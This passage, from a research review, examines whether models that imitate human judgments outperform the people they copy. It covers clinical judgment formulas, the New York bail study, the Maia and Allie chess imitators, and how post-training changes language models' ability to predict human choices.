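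The formula that copies the judge has no remainder, so its correlation with the outcome is G × Rₑ, or 0.31 here. It gains about 0.07 over the clinician by removing inconsistency, and loses about 0.05 by leaving out whatever the clinician got right in a way the linear formula can't represent, such as recognising an informative combination of scores. The copy predicts the outcome better than the clinician whenever the gain is larger than the loss.

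Regression removes the clinician's inconsistency because tiredness and boredom are unrelated to the patient's scores. They raise some ratings and lower others, and the regression leaves this variation in the residual. The fitted model then always gives the same answer for the same scores. If it instead sampled its answers, with as much random variation as the clinician's ratings have around the formula, its correlation would fall to about 0.24, below the clinician's.

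The clinicians' larger problem was the weights they gave the cues. If G rose from 0.68 to 1, the copy's accuracy would rise from 0.31 to 0.46. More ratings from the same clinician can't close this gap, because wrong weights are a systematic bias. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in a 1965 textbook that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of the judges will reproduce it.

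Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical formula, and fitting a formula to it lowered the score to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it also left out valid information in the ratings that it did not capture.

### Random weights

In 1972 the psychologist Robyn Dawes withdrew the natural explanation of these results, which he had given a year earlier. It was that the formula captures the expert's knowledge without the errors she makes on her bad days.

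In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) describes having a research assistant build 10,000 formulas with random weights for each task. The assistant set the direction of each cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, then drew the size of each weight at random. On average, these formulas did about as well as the ones fitted to the experts, and Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation had been wrong.

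*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) has the fullest comparison. The figures are average correlations with the outcome, and those in the last column are for cases not used to fit the formula.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
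| Illinois graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students, judged by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formula fitted to the judges beat the judges in every row, but it beat random weights only in the first row, by 0.01. Equal weights always did better than the formula fitted to the judges, and in the three student tasks they also beat the formula fitted to outcomes. Dawes attributes this to small samples, since a regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue for reliable weights. With 861 patients and 11 cues, the formula fitted to outcomes was clearly best.

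Random weights work because the predictions of a linear formula don't depend much on the exact weights. For example, if one formula weights the first of two uncorrelated cues twice as heavily as the second, and another does the reverse, their predictions still correlate at 0.80. Any formula that uses sensible cues in the right direction will therefore make predictions fairly close to those of the best formula.

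This weakens the claim that the copy captured the expert's skill. The weights that the experts implicitly used were, on the whole, no better than arbitrary ones. The copy mainly learned from the experts whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, which a researcher could often have supplied. Dawes was reluctant to conclude that the weights contained no expertise at all. In a laboratory task where people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses, the copy scored 0.89, compared with 0.84 for random weights and 0.97 for equal weights.

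Dawes argues that experts are still needed to decide what to look at. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a regression fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the features the same doctors had recorded. A model that imitated the severity ratings could not have done this, because the ratings contained almost no information about survival.

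Dawes knew of one published case in which formulas fitted to experts' judgments did worse than the experts. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Several of the ratios had a few extreme values, which a linear formula handles badly, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. A copy can therefore do worse than even an inconsistent expert when the model family is a poor fit. Ranking the firms by assets divided by liabilities classified 80% of them correctly, which was better than both the officers and the formulas.

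### The size of the gain

Two meta-analyses have pooled studies that use the lens model equation. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges' judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and formulas fitted to those judgements had a correlation of 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) used 52 tasks from 35 studies and left out studies in which the judges received feedback. It found an average gain of 0.07 from using the formulas instead of the judges, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13.

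Most of this gain comes from people who were not experts:

| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | about 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Kaufmann and Wittmann's interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so their data are compatible with no gain. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts had a much higher C than novices (0.17 against 0.03). The experts seem to have known useful things that the linear formula missed, and a linear copy loses that knowledge along with their inconsistency.

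Karelaia and Hogarth found that copying helps most when the outcome is predictable from the cues and the judge is inconsistent. It helps less when judges have to find the cues themselves instead of being given them. Both meta-analyses calculate the copy's accuracy from the lens model equation without testing it on new cases, so they probably overstate that accuracy slightly.

In many tasks, the formula did not beat the judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that it did so in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the values they list for each task show 35 gains, 11 losses and six differences of zero to two decimal places. The worst losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came from a study in which clinicians and students guessed people's IQ from their responses to inkblots. Formulas also did worse than managers choosing life insurance salesmen and examiners reading lie-detector charts. They did not improve on forecasts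 of temperature and rainfall in a study that Karelaia and Hogarth single out for its very accurate forecasters.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. The corrected figure comes from a smaller set of tasks, in which experts gain more (0.22) than novices (0.17), the reverse of the pattern above. It seems safest to say that a model of a professional usually does slightly better than the professional, and that nobody has established how much better it does than a good one.

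### Judges and bail

In most of these studies, each rater judged about a hundred cases or fewer. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail hearings in New York City. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the judge must consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the decisions can be compared with a standard that the judges didn't set.

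The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and can represent far more complicated rules than a linear formula. They trained their main algorithm on outcomes, to predict from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record whether he would miss a court date. They trained a second algorithm, which they call the "predicted judge", on decisions, to predict whether a judge would release the defendant.

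Comparing either algorithm with real judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which aren't in the data, and jail every young man who has one. The young men they do release will have a good record after release, and an algorithm trained on those cases might recommend releasing all young men. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

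They solved this by starting with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose outcomes are all known, and asking whom to jail next. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so all judges saw similar defendants, and the stricter judges' extra detentions provide a fair comparison.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of people in the order given by the predicted judge would have reduced them by 13.4%. Ranking by the outcome-trained algorithm would have reduced them further, and the predicted judge achieved roughly half of the algorithm's improvement. The professionals, the model of their decisions and the outcome-trained model ranked in the same order in Goldberg's data, although the model of the professionals did relatively better here.

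Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, to test whether the predicted judge did better only because pooling many judges' decisions can cancel their individual errors. These separate models also outperformed the real judges.

The copy did better than the judges even though it had less information. A judge sees the defendant's manner and clothes, and hears things that aren't recorded in the database. If judges used this extra information well, a copy without it would do worse, as the stock trader's imitator did without some of her information. So whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern must, on average, have misled them. It may have been the defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, but the data can't distinguish these.

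Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the outcome-trained algorithm made every decision. Missed court dates would fall by 24.7% if the number of people in jail stayed the same. Alternatively, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4% if the number of missed court dates stayed the same. These estimates depend on guesses about whether the people judges jailed would have missed court. Under the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have done so, the reduction in missed court dates shrinks to 58% of its original size.

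Judges might also have goals besides preventing missed court dates, in which case some of their apparent mistakes would be deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for several such goals. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests, including for violent crimes. The algorithm kept almost all of its advantage when it was forced to jail no more black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did. But the researchers had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so a judge who jailed fewer parents out of compassion would still look like a judge who predicts badly.

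### Testing for systematic mistakes

The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a more formal way to separate mistakes from preferences in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). With his test, a researcher can check whether any way of weighing missed court dates against jail, combined with accurate predictions and possibly some private information, could have produced a judge's decisions. The researcher doesn't need to know how the judge actually weighs the two.

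Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and half of them miss court. She also jails some first-time defendants, of whom at most 30% would have missed court. If she cares equally about a missed court date in both groups, no single risk threshold can explain her decisions, because she releases riskier people than she jails. Testing for this requires data on outcomes as well as decisions, and the 30% limit has to come from data beyond her own cases, such as the outcomes for lenient judges who release most of the people she would have jailed.

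Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may make mistakes that the test can't detect. The result also depends on the researcher's normative assumption about which characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake. If a judge may legitimately be more lenient towards people with long records, the example above shows no mistake.

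### How inconsistency helps a learner

When outcomes are available, human inconsistency can be useful. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, gives a mathematical model of a recruiter who chooses which job candidates to test. There are two types of candidate, and type 1 is more likely to pass. The recruiter gets a reward r when a candidate passes, but also a private benefit b from choosing type 0, which represents her prejudice. Her mood adds a random amount η to the appeal of type 1 on each occasion. If the two types pass with probabilities p₁ and p₀, she chooses type 1 when

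$$\eta > b - r\,(p_1-p_0)$$

Suppose type 1 passes 60% of the time and type 0 passes 40%, a pass earns a reward of 10, and her prejudice subtracts 5 from the value she gives type 1. She then chooses type 1 only when her mood adds more than 3 to that value. If her moods follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, this happens about 159 times in 1,000 choices. A model trained on her decisions would learn to choose type 0. But a model trained on the test results would learn to choose type 1, because about 60% of the 159 passed, compared with 40% of the others.

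If her moods have a standard deviation of 1, she chooses type 1 about once in 1,000 choices. The record then contains almost no evidence of how type 1 candidates perform, and an algorithm trained on it may preserve her prejudice. Cowgill concludes that algorithms trained on outcomes can correct human bias only when the human decisions are noisy enough. A little noise is enough to correct large, harmful biases, but removing all bias would require conditions he considers unlikely in real data. He adds that experts may be worse sources of training data than less consistent people.

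The noise has to be unrelated to the candidates' quality, as it would be if it came from the weather or a football result. If the recruiter instead chose type 1 candidates only when she noticed something exceptional about them, their pass rate would overstate how well other type 1 candidates would do, which is the selective labels problem again.

In situation 2 of the running example, a learner that could also see what the person gained from each choice would find that A is better and always choose it. But if the person's bias were so strong that they never chose A, the learner would have no evidence that A was better.

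## Chess, where the best move can be checked

In chess the result of the game is the reward, and a computer can estimate how much any move helps or harms a player's chances. Researchers can train a model to imitate human players and check whether its moves are better than theirs. When such a model samples its moves, it makes mistakes about as often as the people it copies. It can play much better than they do if it always chooses its most likely move, but the clearest gains have come from copying weak players.

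### Records, ratings and engines

Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games by 2020. The site records every move and how long the player took over it. It also gives each player a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. The average rating was about 1525 in 2020, and a tenth of players were above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time.

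Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than any human for about twenty years. An engine such as Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and researchers convert the score into a probability of winning. They usually call a move a blunder if it lowers that probability by at least 10 percentage points. Engines aren't perfect, but their errors are tiny compared with an amateur's.

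### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each was trained to predict the next move using 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. The tests used new games and left out opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

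Each network was most accurate for players near its own rating band, usually those one band higher. The network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 52.9% of their moves but only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. Stockfish's choices matched human moves 33–41% of the time. Versions of Stockfish that looked only a few moves ahead still matched strong players better than weak ones, so a weakened engine doesn't make the same mistakes as a weak player.

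Maia normally picks a move without looking ahead. Adding a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move, lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5–10 percentage points. The search probably rules out some tempting moves that people play because they haven't looked far enough ahead.

Maia also copies human mistakes and biases. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia's play for documented human biases, such as following rules of thumb from chess clubs, and found most of them. One exception was the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

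According to Anderson and colleagues, each Maia plays better than the players it learned from, because it resembles a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. The evidence is mixed. Saved Lichess profiles show ratings of 1520 to 1576 in different formats for the version trained on 1100-rated players, but only 1751 to 1761 for the 1900 version.

A later experiment with human opponents gave different figures. The Maia networks performed at a rating of 1251 against players rated about 1100, and at 2138 against players rated about 2500. The weakest Maia therefore seems to be between 150 and 450 rating points stronger than the players it learned from, but it is unclear whether the strongest Maia is better than its own.

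### More accurate copies

Later models predict human moves better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Year | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The new network's predictions changed more smoothly with skill. The probability it gave to the best move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. They add that no model could come close to 100% accuracy, because even one player won't always make the same move in the same position.

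Some of the later improvement comes from giving models information that affected the player's choice. *Otter* (2026) predicted 47.6% of moves from the position alone and 55.2% when it also had the game history and the clock. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individual players using a small number of their games.

The clock can also be used to test directly whether an imitator reproduces mistakes at the right rate. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical models but gave only one of them information about time. They sampled moves from each at a temperature of 1 and scored them with Stockfish.

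In positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left, people blundered in 11.6% of cases. The model that could see the clock blundered in 11.4%, and the model that couldn't in 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock shown to the first model so that it had plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%.

The model without the clock also played slightly worse than people when they had plenty of time. It had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, much as a model that can't distinguish the running example's two situations learns an average of both. Under time pressure, the model with the clock therefore imitated people better but played worse than the model without it.

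### Copying strong players

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a model that treats a chess game like a text in which each move is a word. Allie learned from 91 million human games. Besides the next move, it predicts how long a person would think and who will win. In an experiment on Lichess, versions of Allie and the Maia networks played 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

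Against opponents rated about 1100, Allie performed at 1134 when it sampled moves at their level. This is close to what we would expect from an accurate copy. The results were much worse against opponents rated about 2500:

| How the model chose its moves | Performance rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|
| Maia networks | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move | 2260 |
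| Allie, with the same amount of search on every move | 2318 |
| Allie, with more search where a person would think longer | 2528 |

Always playing the most likely move gained Allie 124 points over sampling, but left it about 240 points below the level it was imitating. Averaging out slips can't explain this shortfall. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and a network that picks a move immediately may be unable to reproduce what that calculation finds. The model may therefore be misspecified for strong players in a way that it isn't for weak ones.

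Search closed the gap and slightly improved the prediction of human moves for players rated 2300 and above, which qualifies the earlier finding that search makes Maia less accurate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that search can improve both strength and prediction in chess and Go if it stays close to the imitator's choices, as measured by KL divergence.

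But a model that searches is no longer only imitating. Allie predicts the outcome of a game as well as the next move, and its search favors positions it predicts are likely wins. It learned to predict outcomes from the results of human games, without a stronger engine.

### The ChessFormer experiments

Zhang and colleagues also used chess to test their theorems about low-temperature sampling and voting. They trained three 50-million-parameter language models on the moves of Lichess games written out as text. The first model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. They called the models ChessFormer, but these are separate from the Chessformer design behind Maia-3.

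The researchers never gave the models a board or the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated in games against the Maia bots.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above the best player in its data, a gap at which the stronger side would normally score about 95%. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

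To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games in which the model capped at 1000 played at near-zero temperature. At each turn, they compared its move with 100 moves sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning after the move | 37.8% | 39.95% |
| Agreement with Stockfish's best move | 22.6% | 29.6% |
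| Move among Stockfish's best five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chances was 2.15 percentage points per move. Most positions contributed little, while some contributed more than 5 points. A weak player can play reasonably well for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders matters more than slightly improving every move. The model became stronger than the players it imitated but did not come close to the optimal policy. Its move differed from Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time.

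### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because its data were less diverse. They propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They measured diversity by the entropy of people's moves, which is higher when players choose many different moves. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as they expected.

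However, entropy falls both when players agree on the right move and when they agree on the same wrong one. Consider three invented positions:

| How players choose | Entropy | Average player correct | Most common move correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 40%, six others 10% each | 2.5 bits | 40% | Yes |
| Best move 90%, one other 10% | 0.5 bits | 90% | Yes |
| Best move 40%, one tempting mistake 60% | 1.0 bits | 40% | No |

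The second and third positions both have less diversity than the first. In the second, voting still works but has few random errors left to remove. In the third, voting makes play worse. Low entropy could therefore mean either few random errors or many shared ones. The entropy figures also cover only positions that occurred more than 100 times in the sample, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

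Shared errors are common in chess. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2's most likely move is not the best one at low ratings but is the best one from some higher rating onwards. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million such positions in which the move predicted for the weakest players was a blunder. When the model imitates those players, lowering the temperature would make it blunder more often in these positions.

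The original Maia networks are also evidence that players of different strengths share habits. The versions trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move 65% of the time, more often than either matched the strongest version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. But some of those shared choices may be harmless preferences between equally good moves.

But this evidence doesn't show that shared errors caused the third model to fail. Jiao and colleagues used positions where weak players go wrong and Maia-2 predicts that strong players won't, yet the models trained on weaker players gained from voting. Shared errors could explain the failure only if they made up a larger part of 1500-rated players' mistakes than of weaker players' mistakes. That is plausible, since players may stop making careless slips before they correct their misunderstandings. Researchers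 could test this by measuring how often the most common move is also the engine's best move in each of the three datasets.

A simpler explanation may be that the models are limited. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about the same strength, even though the second learned from better players. Any model of that size that plays from a text record might struggle to get far past 1500, whatever its data. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) compared starting points for models that imitate grandmasters. Raising the rating threshold for the starting model's data brought only small gains, while a starting model from another project was much better. Allie, which has seven times as many parameters as ChessFormer, performed at 2260 when it played its most likely moves, so 1500 is not a general ceiling for imitation.

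### Recovering better moves from a weak imitator

An imitator may have learned more about chess than its moves show. Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 still represents important features of the board, such as a threat to a piece, when it is set to play like a beginner. Simple classifiers could identify 172 such features from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting.

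They then retrained only the final layer, which turns that internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 features to choose the best move. On new positions with the same feature, accuracy at the lowest skill setting rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The retrained layers did much worse on positions that depended on other features, so the gain wasn't a general improvement at chess.

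Maia-2 had therefore learned enough to find most of these moves, but its training rewarded it for predicting that beginners would miss them. Jiao and colleagues had to supply the best moves to change this. They chose positions that Maia-2 already got right at its highest setting, so the result may not extend to mistakes that strong players also make.

### Imitating people and learning from self-play

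Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learns chess without using human games. It starts with a network that moves at random and uses search to look ahead from each position, which produces better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict the search's moves and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the next round of search.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million self-play games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Each Maia network learned from the same number of human games and reached a strength within the range of ordinary club players. The only advantage of self-play games as data is that their moves improve during training, because each round uses the results of games to correct the previous round's play.

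Monroe and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the network's design. They trained the same basic design on human games to make Maia-3, and on stored games that Leela had played against itself to make a network for Leela. The Leela network improved the engine by more than 100 rating points over an earlier network of similar size. Versions of Leela with the new design then won three online engine tournaments that included Stockfish.

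The new Leela network also learned by imitation. It was trained to predict the moves that Leela's search had favoured, much as Maia-3 was trained to predict people's moves. So the limit on playing strength in these experiments came from the demonstrator, not from maximum likelihood. A copy of a superhuman player can be extremely strong, but somebody first has to produce that player, and Leela's developers did so by using each game's result as a reward. Douglas and colleagues' card-playing model improved in a similar way when it trained on its own games.

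### A reward that everyone knows

All these comparisons depend on having an agreed reward. Stockfish can identify a popular move as a blunder because the rules of chess define winning. Self-play works for the same reason. If the running example were a chess position, an engine could show that A is better than B in situation 2, and the person's bias would be obvious. Outside games, there is often no such engine, and a choice most people make may be a shared mistake or a shared preference.

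Even in chess, the engine's standard may differ from the player's, as it did for the father who let his daughter win. A player with three seconds left may sensibly play the first safe-looking move, because thinking longer would lose the game on time. Stockfish measures how much the move worsened the position but not the time it saved, so some of the blunders in Dziwniel and Lu's data may have been reasonable decisions.

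## Models trained on human text and on choice experiments

Language models usually go through two stages of training, and only the first is plain imitation. Developers train a model to predict the next word of human-written text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. Researchers can compare the two objectives by testing a model before and after the second stage. In most tests, the second stage makes the model worse at predicting people's choices. A model that exaggerates people's mistakes also predicts their choices badly, so this result doesn't show that the model itself chooses better.

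### Before and after further training

The first stage produces a base model. It is a maximum-likelihood imitator of human text, so its loss is lowest when it continues a text just as people would, mistakes included. The second stage, called post-training, takes several forms. In instruction tuning, the model imitates selected good replies to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. In reasoning training, the model works through problems step by step and receives a reward for correct answers.

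The reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the policy that this training would ideally reach:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model has copied the person in situation 2 of the running example, so it chooses A 30% of the time. If the rewards are the true values, 10 for A and 6 for B, and β is 2, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the model chooses A 76% of the time. But if the raters share the person's bias and score B four points above A, the same training makes the model choose A only about 5% of the time.

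### Predicting people in experiments

The largest comparison so far uses Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the data from researchers who answered a public call. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, participants press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant correctly presses E for "bloodshed" but presses R for "seaplane". A model that confidently predicts E, the correct answer, for "seaplane" therefore has a high loss on that response.

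Binz and colleagues measured how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted these responses. On average across experiments, post-trained models did worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

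The gap for instruction-tuned models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap comes from changes in post-training.

Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, which could explain the result even if the model's most likely answers stayed the same. In situation 1, a model that chose A 95% of the time would have a log loss of 0.93, compared with 0.61 for an exact copy of the person. But both models would give A the higher probability, so the likeliest response from either would match her choice 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's likeliest response matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so post-training must also have changed which response was most likely in some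 models.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

Giving the models details about each participant, including age, nationality and any clinical diagnosis where known, changed prediction accuracy by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Such details are often used to make a model imitate a particular kind of person.

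### Training on choices directly

Further training can also make a model more human-like if its objective is to predict human choices. Centaur is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 holds 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, and it predicted people better than its base model did by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

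A model much smaller than Centaur can do nearly as well on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With the right settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in the same experiments. Training on human choices lowered the average log loss of their eight main models by 0.19, while going from the smallest to the largest model in a family lowered it by only about 0.02.

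After this training, all eight models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, which means they typically assigned a probability of about 60% to the response the person chose. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to the limit of how well these choices can be predicted. If so, most of the remaining loss is the entropy of people's choices, which no imitator can remove. But Oh and Gobet accept that the data might contain patterns this kind of training can't extract.

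Such models use the content of the task. Some critics had suspected that they ignore it and just continue the pattern of a participant's earlier responses. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw and of the feedback they received with placeholders. The models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

Model size mattered more in unfamiliar experiments. On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the models had not trained on, the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best base model that had no training on choices, but all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar experiments. The models had learned how people behave in particular experiments better than how people make decisions in general.

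### When worse prediction means better choices

A model can predict people less accurately because it makes better choices than they do or because it makes worse ones. In situation 1, a model that chooses A 90% of the time and one that chooses it 42.5% of the time both have a log loss of 0.765. The first earns 9.6 on average and the second earns 7.7, while the person earns 8.8. Binz and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether post-trained models make better decisions than people.

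Shapira and colleagues found some evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting human decisions. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The people were playing against language models, though they didn't know this for certain. After excluding pairs that gave unusable predictions, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base models were still clearly better when both versions received the same plain-text prompt.

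The result reversed in simpler tasks, where post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. In the bargaining game, they won more comparisons than they lost on the first round (61 to 32) but lost most of them on later rounds (4 to 82).

Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves a model's predictions towards what theory recommends, which makes them more accurate when people follow the theory. In the single-round games, they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models' predictions. In longer games, people reward cooperation and retaliate against bad treatment, and the base models predicted this behaviour better than the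 post-trained models did.

This is weak evidence that post-trained models choose better. The models were predicting other people's moves, and the equilibrium move isn't always the most profitable one against real opponents, because a player may earn more by exploiting an opponent's frequent mistakes.

The lottery result also seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment. This may be partly because the studies scored predictions differently. Suppose 55%, 50% and 45% of people choose the first option in three problems, and a model predicts 95%, 50% and 5%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with people's choices, but its log loss is very poor. Post-trained models could therefore be better at judging which lotteries people find more attractive while greatly overstating how many people choose them.

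### Where the biases come from

Language models show many of the biases that psychologists have found in people. For example, a model might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. It could have learned this bias by imitating human text, or post-training could have added it.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated these causes by swapping the instruction data of two models. The study took two base models, OLMo and T5, whose post-trained versions had different biases, and tuned each three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. It then tested the resulting models for 32 biases by comparing their answers to two versions of a question. To measure anchoring, for instance, one version asked how much of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asked whether the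 allocation should be more than 74%.

The models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. A standard measure of how well a grouping separates the models, with a maximum of 1, was 0.10 when the researchers grouped them by base model, 0.03 by instruction data, and 0.01 at random. Even the base-model groups overlapped a lot. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

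This doesn't show that the models learned their biases by copying biased people. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from. Before tuning, both also showed little of the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues report the change. One is the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score for this bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning brought out tendencies hidden in the base models. Alternatively, base models may be so bad at answering questions in this format that their biases don't show.

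*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) similarly found that post-training in three families of small models changed the strength of social stereotypes only modestly and left them in much the same places inside the network.

### Copying a mistake that the text calls a mistake

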